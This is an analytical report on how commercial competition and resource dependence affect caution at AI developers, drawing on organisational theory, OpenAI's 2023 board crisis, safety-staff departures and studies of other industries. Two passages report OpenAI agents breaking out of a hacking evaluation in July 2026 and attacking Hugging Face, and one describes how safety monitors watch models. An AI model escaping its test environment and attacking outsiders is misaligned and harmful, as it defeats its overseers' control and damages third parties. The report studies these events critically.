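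The theory may work better for the far larger number of start-ups that build products on other companies' models. A frontier developer may stay open even if it consistently loses to its rivals. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories, for example, belong to companies that earn most of their money from advertising and can keep funding AI research for as long as their leaders want to.

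## Who gains power inside an AI company when it depends on sales and investment?

Unlike Google DeepMind and Meta, OpenAI has to keep persuading outsiders to pay for its next model. That dependence can change who makes decisions inside the company, and therefore how soon it releases models, even if nobody changes their mind.

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) sets out the theory of resource dependence, in which those who supply or secure an organisation's critical resources gain power over it. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) traces the idea to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued that A has power over B if A controls something that B values and can't get elsewhere. The dependence can be mutual. For example, General Motors relied on Fisher Body for car bodies, but it also bought most of what Fisher made.

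Two of Pfeffer and Salancik's case studies are about firms that sold to governments. In one, Israeli managers whose firms made a larger share of their sales to the government were willing to give up more profit to invest in an area it wanted to develop. In the other, American defence contractors that depended more on the government gave more encouraging replies to women looking for work, as affirmative action law required. Dependence makes a company more likely to do what its funders want. That could include more testing, so dependence doesn't necessarily make a company less careful.

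Companies try to limit their dependence by finding other suppliers, forming alliances, giving a supplier's representative a seat on the board or buying the supplier. Davis and Cobb warn that some of the early evidence for this was weak because Pfeffer and Salancik compared whole industries, whose averages may not describe individual firms. By the 1990s, companies rarely gave board seats to their main suppliers or bankers.

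### Which departments gain power

In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), Hickson, Hinings and colleagues argued that a department gains power if it copes with an uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation, if nobody else could do this instead, and if other departments' work depends on it. A team that alone understands a problem may still have little power if everyone else can keep working without a solution.

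In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalls that the project began with a footnote about the French sociologist Michel Crozier. Crozier had studied maintenance workers who gained power by removing information from the files and keeping it from machine operators and engineers. Hickson's team tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories, which all had the same simple set of departments, and he says the results were clear. Later support was weaker. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory.

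Charles Perrow compared departments in twelve manufacturing firms. According to *Power within organizations* (2012), staff judged sales the most powerful department in ten of them, and research and development almost always came last. Perrow attributed sales' power to its position between the firm and its customers. He had expected research to do better in firms whose work was unpredictable, but it didn't. He suggested that a department that already has power can steer the company towards problems that only it can handle.

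*Intraorganizational power in high technology organizations*, a later study modelled on Perrow's, found that research and development was the most powerful department in high-technology firms. AI developers are probably more like these firms than like Perrow's manufacturers, because a better model attracts both customers and investors. But safety researchers are only one part of a research department, and their work may not attract customers or investors.

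### A test in a university

Salancik and Pfeffer published a more detailed test in 1974, using 29 departments at the University of Illinois. The head of each department rated the power of every department on an eight-point scale. Salancik and Pfeffer then used correlations to compare these ratings with what each department provided to the university, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no link.

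| What the department provided | Correlation with its rated power |
|---|---|
| Share of its staff paid from restricted funds, such as outside grants | 0.76 |
| Restricted funds received | 0.72 |
| National reputation | 0.66 |
| Number of graduate students | 0.62 |
| Undergraduate teaching | 0.14 |

Outside money was most closely linked to a department's power, although department heads ranked grants only fourth out of seven resources in importance to the university. They ranked undergraduates third, but teaching them gave a department little power, perhaps because so many other departments could do the same.

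Salancik and Pfeffer also expected power to matter most in dividing up a scarce resource that most departments needed. Graduate fellowships ranked highest on both scarcity and need, and a department's rated power correlated at 0.58 with its share of them. For summer fellowships for staff, which department heads considered less critical, the correlation was only 0.15. But the correlation for graduate fellowships fell to about 0.25 once Salancik and Pfeffer accounted for objective criteria, so powerful departments may have received more graduate fellowships largely because they had a better claim to them.

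The university's general budget showed a similar pattern. In a companion study, Pfeffer et al. found that the more powerful a department was, the less its resources depended on its workload and on student demand for its courses. Pfeffer and William Moore later compared two University of California campuses and found that power had a stronger effect at the campus with scarcer resources.

At an AI company, computing power is scarce and almost every research team needs it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". In December 2025, after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models were often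 refused credits or given too few to test their ideas.

That is what Salancik and Pfeffer would have expected, but OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the account, saying that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power. Both accounts could be true if most of that research is on language models. Unlike Salancik and Pfeffer, outsiders have no figures for each team's share, so they can't tell whether a refused request reflected the team's lack of power or the merits of its project.

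### How staff grow alike

A company's outlook can also change because people join and leave. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that people are attracted to organisations that suit them, organisations hire people similar to their existing staff, and those who don't fit tend to leave. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) explains how this cycle of attraction, selection and attrition makes an organisation's staff more alike over time.

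Suppose a company has 100 staff, half of whom are cautious about releasing models. Each year 20% of the cautious staff and 10% of the others leave. If the company fills the vacancies from a pool that is half cautious, the cautious share of staff falls to 37% after ten years and eventually settles at a third. If it instead hires cautious people in proportion to their current share of the staff, that share falls to 27% after ten years and keeps falling.

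Evidence for the model is mixed. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues) studied about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that personality differed between organisations, as the model implies. But with so many managers, even small differences would be statistically significant. *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (Denton, 1999) found that personality varied less among employees who had stayed longer, as we would expect if misfits leave.

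There is less evidence for the first step in the cycle. *Do People Make the Place?* examined people who had job offers from the same two organisations. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organisation and those who chose the other. Attitudes to AI risk might sort people more strongly than personality does, if people who think the work is too dangerous decline to do it.

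### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it later set up a business to raise money, the non-profit's board kept control, with a duty to the organisation's mission and not to its investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned to the post five days later.

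OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company depended on others for money, data centres and staff. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had committed about $13 billion and supplied the data centres. After the dismissal, it offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to any staff who wanted to follow them. The dismissal also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned.

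The employees' threat was credible because Microsoft had the computers they needed and a licence to OpenAI's technology. It could have hired most of OpenAI's staff without buying the company, much as it did with Inflection four months later. But Microsoft also depended on OpenAI's models for its own products, so it had good reason to help restore the company instead of breaking it up. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took part in the negotiations. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. One of the other three, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had signed the employees' letter after the vote.

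Resource dependence explains why the board lost, but not whether it lost because it was cautious, because Microsoft and the staff would have had the same leverage if the board had dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to safety. Sutskever and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had raised concerns about safety and commercialisation, but the complaints against Altman also included allegations of lying and abusive behaviour. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, said that the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. In 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board had hired to review the events, attributed them to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

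By contrast, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, candour and safety weren't entirely separate issues, because a board can't oversee safety without accurate information.

The board's handling of the dismissal may also explain much of the outcome. The board gave Microsoft almost no warning and gave staff no detailed explanation of what Altman had done. Employees could reasonably have concluded that the directors were about to destroy the company for no good reason, and many also stood to lose a lot of money if the share sale collapsed. A board that had documented its reasons for firing Altman and chosen a successor the staff trusted might have won, even though it depended on the same people.

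Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power*, defend internal politics as one of the few ways to keep an organisation responsive to its circumstances. They think formal authority tends to shield the organisation from those circumstances. On this view, Altman's return brought OpenAI's leadership back into line with the people it depended on. But the founders had given the board formal authority so that it could resist those people when the mission required it. What investors want is also poor evidence of whether a model is safe.

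### The 2024 departures

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. According to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024), Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

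Leike's complaint fits the theory of Hickson and colleagues. As Bloomberg noted, the systems Leike's team was studying didn't exist yet. Even if nobody else could do the team's work, OpenAI could train and sell its current models without that work, so the team had little power when it competed with product teams for chips.

Other safety researchers left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April, later estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Some of those who left probably had other reasons to go. Sutskever's position had been awkward since he voted to dismiss Altman. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August 2024, said he wanted to concentrate on alignment research and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

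Commercial pressure may also push out researchers regardless of their views on safety. The Irish Times linked three later departures to OpenAI's shift of resources towards ChatGPT. Andrea Vallone worked on how models should respond to users in distress, but Jerry Tworek was a vice-president of research and Tom Cunningham was an economist.

Vallone then joined Anthropic, where she reports to Leike (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). Former OpenAI staff had also founded Anthropic. When careful people move from one developer to another, the industry as a whole doesn't become less careful, but the two companies differ more in how careful they are. Which company grows faster then has more effect on how careful the industry's decision-makers are. People like Leike gain influence by having moved if Anthropic grows faster than OpenAI, and lose it if Anthropic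 grows more slowly.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) quotes him as saying that staff constantly faced pressures "to set aside what matters most". In the longer passage in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, Sharma wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and throughout society, and he didn't name any decision that he thought Anthropic got wrong.

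### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's old structure limited what investors could earn and left the non-profit in control of the business. As the company needed more money, investors began to attach conditions. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert into a more conventional company within two years. The following spring, SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

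OpenAI first planned to end its non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose objections could have blocked the change. That October, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and removed the limits on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business. By 2026 it owned 22.5% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 23.3%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

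Resource dependence explains both halves of this compromise. OpenAI needed money from investors, so they were able to get the limits on their returns removed. It also needed legal permission from the attorneys general, which is why the non-profit kept the right to choose directors. Elon Musk, another co-founder, had sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether he was right.

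A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's leaders wanted the same thing as the investors. The leaders had much to gain from a company that could raise money more easily, and may also have believed that the mission required it. Investors' conditions would then have given them a reason to move faster, or a convenient argument for what they already planned to do. The Foundation still has formal authority similar to the old board's, but its directors know that after the old board used that authority to fire Sam Altman, he returned within days and most of the board's members left.

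### Do safety failures give safety staff more power?

If the theory is right, safety staff should gain power once safety failures threaten a company's money, customers or legal permission to operate. OpenAI provided something of a test in July 2026, when its AI agents broke out of an evaluation of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. The attack showed that controlling models was a problem for current systems as well as future ones.

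The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's new safeguards to that attack and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says a model must now pass a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

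That requirement should make safety staff more powerful in the sense Hickson and colleagues meant, because product teams now have to wait for them. But the post doesn't clearly give them a veto, since it says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and that a committee of the Foundation's board may oversee them. Executives might still overrule a reviewer when a launch is valuable enough.

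Some computing power has also moved to safety monitoring. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the new monitoring increases computing use by about a fifth. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% applies only to the computing used to run the monitored models. If those models accounted for 30% of OpenAI's computing, for example, monitoring them would add 6% to the total.

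Not all of that spending strengthens safety staff, either. According to Xataka, inexpensive detectors scan a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI agents, which investigate further. As the agents become able to do more of this work reliably, the people who used to do it become easier to replace. Crozier's maintenance workers avoided this by keeping their knowledge to themselves. Safety researchers share theirs when they publish their methods and automate their tests, which may make models safer but weaken the researchers' own position.

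Anthropic moved people as well as computing power. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. In late 2026, as it postponed its next training run, it began transferring more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These people are scarce, and taking them off work that leads more directly to new products is expensive, so the transfers are better evidence of a change in priorities than a new policy document would be.

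It is less clear that the theory explains the transfer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Having seen what happened at OpenAI, the company may have been acting before a failure could threaten its resources. But Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the announcement came two weeks after Anthropic's record stock-market listing. Anthropic may have needed investors' approval less after raising that money, which fits Shleifer's view that firms behave better when they have profits to spare. Amodei may also simply have thought the transfer was right, and Anthropic's trust and founder shares give shareholders less power to overrule him than they would have at most companies.

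A larger safety department doesn't necessarily have more say. Engineers who transfer from a training team may keep that team's attitudes and may return to it once the immediate work is finished. But senior engineers could give safety projects a standing that specialists lacked in 2024. We would learn more from a case in which safety staff wanted to hold back a finished model, a rival was about to release a similar one, and investors were impatient.

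Some staff doubt that their side would win such a dispute. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

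People who talk to a journalist are probably more worried than their colleagues, so Mills's report can't show how common these fears are. The models her sources worried about were also still unreleased, which suggests that caution had some influence in both companies, whether it came from safety staff or executives. Safety staff, like any department, gain power when others believe that only they can handle a serious problem. This is a reason to judge their warnings by the evidence rather than by how much power the staff gain from them, but it doesn't mean that they exaggerate the danger.

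Employees of AI companies also called for restraint in a 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Resource dependence theory predicts that such a letter has more influence when its signatories are harder to replace and more likely to leave. The 2023 letter worked because almost the whole company signed it and Microsoft was ready to hire everyone who did. A safety team that threatened to resign alone would have less leverage, and if it did resign, the company would lose some of its most cautious people.

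Staff may lose their leverage anyway. Entrepreneur reports that Amodei worries AI could soon build more powerful AI without human involvement. A developer with such a system would depend much less on its researchers and could more easily ignore 700 employees who threatened to leave.

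## What happened in other industries when competition increased?

Nobody can yet compare how careful AI developers are across hundreds of releases. Economists have more data on older industries, where thousands of firms face different numbers of rivals. In most of their studies, they test whether firms changed their conduct when competition grew, which is the incentive effect. They very rarely also test whether lenient firms took business from strict ones.

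### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires cars to pass emissions tests, which licensed private garages carry out. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less. Most garages also do repairs, which bring in far more money than the tests, and a driver whose car passes is more likely to come back. A garage therefore has a reason to pass a car that should fail.

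*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared pass rates by the number of rivals within 0.2 miles of each garage, adjusting for the area and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. On average, each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate, which averaged 93%. Since only 7% of cars fail, that rise is equivalent to about one in eighty failing cars. The rise associated with the first rival seems to be about three times the average.

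Bennett and colleagues couldn't observe cheating directly, so they looked at cases where it would be pointless or difficult. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles have no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of rivals. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and competition had almost no effect on their results. Cars built since 2001 are harder to pass fraudulently because the rules allow fewer missing readings from the onboard computer. Each extra rival raised the pass rate for older cars by 0.25 points but had no effect on the rate for these newer ones. This pattern is hard to explain without manipulation, although the researchers caution that they can't definitively show that competition caused it.

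The study also has some evidence of selection. Owners were 11% less likely to return to a garage the following year if it had failed their car. But the loss of business may be small. About 42% of cars return to the same garage the next year, so with an 11% reduction a garage loses roughly 4.6 of every 100 customers it fails. A garage that fails 10% of cars would lose only about 0.23 more of every 100 customers each year than one that fails 5%. Some owners probably didn't return because they had sold or scrapped the car, which would make the true effect smaller. The effect would be larger if drivers told one another which garages were lenient.

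New garages reacted most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage. But with no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was 0.96 points lower than an established one's. On these estimates, new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had five or more rivals nearby, and the average number of nearby rivals was 1.6. So it isn't clear that the arrival of new garages made the industry more lenient overall.

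About a fifth of the garages stopped testing during the four years. The paper doesn't compare their pass rates with those of the garages that continued, which would have tested selection directly. Regulators remove some garages for cheating. New York revoked 66 licences in 2010, whereas roughly 560 garages a year stopped testing over the period, so customers probably had more influence than inspectors over which ones survived.

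Earlier research by two of the same economists, Lamar Pierce and Jason Snyder, found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. Leniency in this trade seems to depend more on the firm than on the inspector. If AI companies were similar, a careful researcher who joined a hasty developer would do little to change it. But a founder or chief scientist has much more power to change a company's habits than a garage inspector does.

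### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the grade, but the borrower usually pays for it and wants it to be high. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the business until a third, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

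*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings was 14 percentage points higher, S&P rated firms in that industry 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to one firm in five moving up one step, such as from A− to A. When the paper compares the same firms over time and controls for their finances, the estimate falls to about one firm in nine and is only weakly significant.

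The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, one version of the analysis found that firms S&P considered speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it considered safe. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn think that competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $1 million by inflating a rating, but runs a 10% risk of ruining its reputation and losing all its future profits. If those profits are worth $15 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the agency does better by being honest. If a new rival halves those profits, the expected loss falls to $0.75 million and the agency does better by inflating the rating. The economist Johannes Hörner has shown that competition can also have the opposite effect, because a firm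 with a bad reputation loses more business when customers can go elsewhere. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on what the customers want, and the agencies' customers were the borrowers, who wanted high ratings.

The finding that ratings rose is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also measured competition by Fitch's share but controlled for unobserved differences between industries. They found no relation between that share and the level of ratings. The original estimate was already weak under its strictest controls, so the claim is doubtful. The separate finding about defaults relies on the same comparison between industries and is open to a similar objection.

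If the original estimates are right, selection would account for a little over a quarter of the rise in the average rating. Becker and Milbourn mention in a footnote that Fitch rated the same bonds about 0.2 steps higher than the other two agencies did. Selection toward Fitch, whose share rose from 10% to 33%, would therefore have raised the average rating by 0.23 × 0.2, or about 0.05 steps. By the more cautious estimate, the established agencies raised their own ratings by 0.18 steps over the same period. They still issued two-thirds of all ratings, so this added about 0.12 steps to the average. The calculation is only a rough guide because it mixes estimates for firms with estimates for bonds and assumes that Fitch's own standards never changed.

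Fitch's leniency may not have caused its growth, since Fitch also bought two smaller agencies in 2000. And a borrower had little to gain by avoiding a strict agency, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States and publish the rating even if the borrower refuses to pay for it.

The incentive effect and the selection effect can also work against each other. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. The evidence suggested that DBRS was relatively lenient. If so, its growth made the average rating more generous while S&P and Moody's became stricter. Those two may have wanted to be seen as more rigorous, though the researchers also found that pressure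 from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

### Mortgage lenders and carmakers

Something similar happened in American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis. Giovanni Dell'Ariccia, Deniz Igan and Luc Laeven (2012), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, found that established lenders relaxed their standards when large new lenders entered their area. Standards also fell further where lenders sold more of their loans to investors, and so kept less of the risk. The established lenders were responding to incentives, but there was probably some selection too, since specialists in risky loans grew quickly during the boom. New Century, one of the largest of these specialists, went bankrupt in 2007, after it had already made the loans.

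Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that could detect laboratory tests and change how the cars ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research on the wider industry that linked fiercer competition to more cheating. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by how many similar models buyers could choose instead. This is again evidence about conduct, and doesn't show that carmakers that cheated took customers from honest ones.

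### Races to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so teams working on the same protein race one another. Each structure goes into a public database, the Protein Data Bank, with objective scores for how well it fits the experimental data.

Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 of these structures in *Race to the Bottom*. They estimated each protein's potential, meaning how often other scientists were likely to cite a paper about it. They used only facts known before the work began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner,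 and the quality scores of those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the lower quality of work on important proteins. Larger proteins are generally harder to work on, but allowing for size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups cared less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams' structures. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker in their work. In a separate survey experiment, scientists said they would work faster and do fewer checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

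Another possibility is that careless scientists choose famous proteins. To test this, Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same lead scientist. The quality gap shrank from about 0.67 to 0.49 standard deviations, so about a quarter of it may reflect who chose which project, while three-quarters remained among projects run by the same scientist. The difference in speed also shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Of all these studies, this comparison most clearly separates changes in how people behave from differences between people. But the only sorting it examines is scientists' choice of projects, so it doesn't show whether the hasty ones went on to get more grants, students or senior posts.

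Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though winners received more attention. This suggests that a careful scientist who comes second keeps much of the reward. Scientists rush anyway, so competition can strongly affect behaviour even where it removes few careful people.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but this cost more than it would have for the first team to slow down, because improving a structure usually takes a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

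### Hospitals, airlines and other cases where quality held up

In 2006 the government gave National Health Service patients in England more choice of hospital for planned treatment, while paying hospitals a fixed price for each type of case. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals that had many alternatives nearby with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform, in *Death by Market Power* (2013). Patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die and went home sooner, at no extra cost.

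*The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper and colleagues, 2015) estimates that having one more rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and also improved survival after heart attacks. Because a hospital's quality might itself affect how many rivals it has, the study used differences in hospital numbers that had political causes. Governments avoid closing hospitals in closely fought constituencies, which leaves some areas with more hospitals.

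Both hospital studies mainly measure an incentive effect, because the hospitals themselves improved. Competition could do little to remove bad hospitals, since the government decided which ones closed.

American airlines faced much more competition after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and fatal accidents kept getting rarer. Financial pressure can still make airlines less safe. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that less profitable American carriers tended to have more accidents between 1957 and 1986, especially the smaller ones. As Shleifer would expect, firms with money to spare behaved better. But Congress left federal safety rules in place when it deregulated prices, so airlines still had to maintain their planes however hard they competed.

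Competition doesn't always lower quality, even among people who sell financial judgements. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk that found benefits from competition among analysts who forecast companies' earnings. These analysts earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts, and it soon becomes clear whether they were right. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study that found ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began competing with A.M. Best, the established agency.

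### Comparing the industries

| Industry | What can the buyer see? | Who bears the harm? | Are prices fixed? | When do failures appear? | Quality under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The result, and wants a pass | The public | Yes | Seldom traced to the garage | Fell |
| Corporate credit ratings | The grade, and wants a high one | Investors | No | Often years later | Fell, but disputed |
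| Mortgages before 2008 | Approval, and wants it | Borrowers, lenders and investors | No | Months or years later | Fell |
| Protein structures | Published quality scores | Later researchers | There is no price | Measurable at publication | Fell |
| English hospitals | Some signs of quality | Patients | Yes | Often within weeks | Rose |
| Airline safety | Little, except after a crash | Passengers and the airline | No, after 1978 | Rarely, but at once | Held up |

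Competition made New York's garages worse because drivers want their cars to pass inspection, and it made England's hospitals better because patients want to recover. Both had fixed prices, so fixed prices don't explain the difference. When firms can't compete on price, they compete harder on whatever else their customers value.

Letting buyers see quality isn't enough either. Anyone can look up the scores of a protein structure, but journals and other scientists still give most of the credit to the team that published first. Airline passengers know almost nothing about maintenance, but regulators check it for them.

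Who bears the harm seems to matter most. Quality fell where the person choosing the firm could pass much of the harm to someone else, and it rose or held where that person was also at risk. Slow feedback probably makes the decline worse. But six industries are too few to separate the effects of four features, especially when the features tend to occur together, so this is only a plausible reading.

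### Where AI products fit

A single AI product can resemble several of these industries at once. A programmer who uses a coding assistant soon notices if it invents functions or deletes files, and suffers the consequences. The programmer is like a hospital patient here, and competition should push developers to fix such faults. But a customer who wants help breaking into someone else's network is more like the driver who wants a pass, and a model that refuses may lose that customer to one that complies. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable for their users while weakening protections for everyone else.

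A product can harm outsiders before it goes on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test at OpenAI, so no buyer could have prevented the attack by choosing a more careful developer.

Prices for AI products aren't fixed, so a careful developer could try to keep its customers by charging less, which New York's garages couldn't do. That would be difficult for a company that already needs outside money to train its next model. A developer can also repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas a lender can't easily take back a bad mortgage. But the developer can't repair or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

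A wrong answer from an AI product may be obvious within seconds, but a hidden flaw in software that an AI wrote might go unnoticed for years. Some of the harms that people fear most have never happened, so buyers have no record of them by which to compare developers. Airlines have accident statistics and structural biologists have an agreed measure of quality, but there is no comparable measure of the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe. A later team also could not repair the damage from a catastrophe the way later teams repaired the damage from rushed protein structures.

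Another difference is that New York had more than 11,000 garages, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Having few companies may offer less protection from the effects of competition than it seems to, because the first rival raised a garage's pass rate the most, and the rate kept rising until the garage had about five or six rivals.

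## Did releasing early give AI companies more influence, and did waiting cost them?

There are so few frontier developers that the best available evidence comes from two occasions when some of them held back a model they could have released. In 2022 OpenAI opened a chatbot to the public while Google and Anthropic kept theirs private. In 2026 all three delayed or restricted something.

### How an early lead could last

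A first-mover advantage is a benefit a company gets from entering a market before its rivals. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery traced it to three sources. The first company may stay ahead in technology because it learns from experience or protects its inventions. It may secure scarce resources before others need them. And its customers may stay because switching products takes money or effort.

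In AI, these three sources could form a loop. A developer that releases a good product early attracts users, who bring in revenue and from whom it learns things it couldn't learn from testing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei said that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have it. With revenue, or the prospect of it, the developer can then get suppliers to sign long contracts for computing power. It uses the added computing power to train a better model, which attracts more users.

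By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of future spending on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). A developer that signs such contracts first leaves fewer chips for the others, but it also has to keep earning enough to pay for them, so a later pause could cost it more.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued early on that such forces would concentrate the industry. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving each additional customer costs little. If training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20 a year, a developer with 100 million customers has an average cost of $30 per customer in the first year, while one with 10 million has an average cost of $120. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable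 models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They rejected a Google engineer's argument, made in a memo that leaked in May 2023, that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real protection from competitors.

They thought first-mover advantages were high, but that a company could keep them only by continuing to spend heavily on its products, marketing and distribution. They expected models behind the frontier to face intense competition.

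How much of a lead survives depends on every link in the loop, and a lead can shrink even when each link is fairly strong. Suppose a developer with 1% more users than its rival earns 0.9% more revenue, each extra 1% of revenue buys 0.8% more computing power, and each extra 1% of computing power attracts 0.7% more users to the next model. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 0.5, so the lead roughly halves with each new model. A developer that starts with 60% of the users has 55% after one new model and 51% after three. If the three numbers multiplied to 1, it would keep its 60%. If they multiplied to 1.5, it would have 80% after three models.

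Lieberman and Montgomery also listed disadvantages of going first. Followers can copy the pioneer at lower cost, wait until it is clear what customers want, and exploit a change in technology that the pioneer is slow to notice. Copying seems especially important in AI. Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, a rival that matched a model six months later would pay half as much. He added that developers' spending had still risen about tenfold a year, because they spent the savings, and more, on better models.

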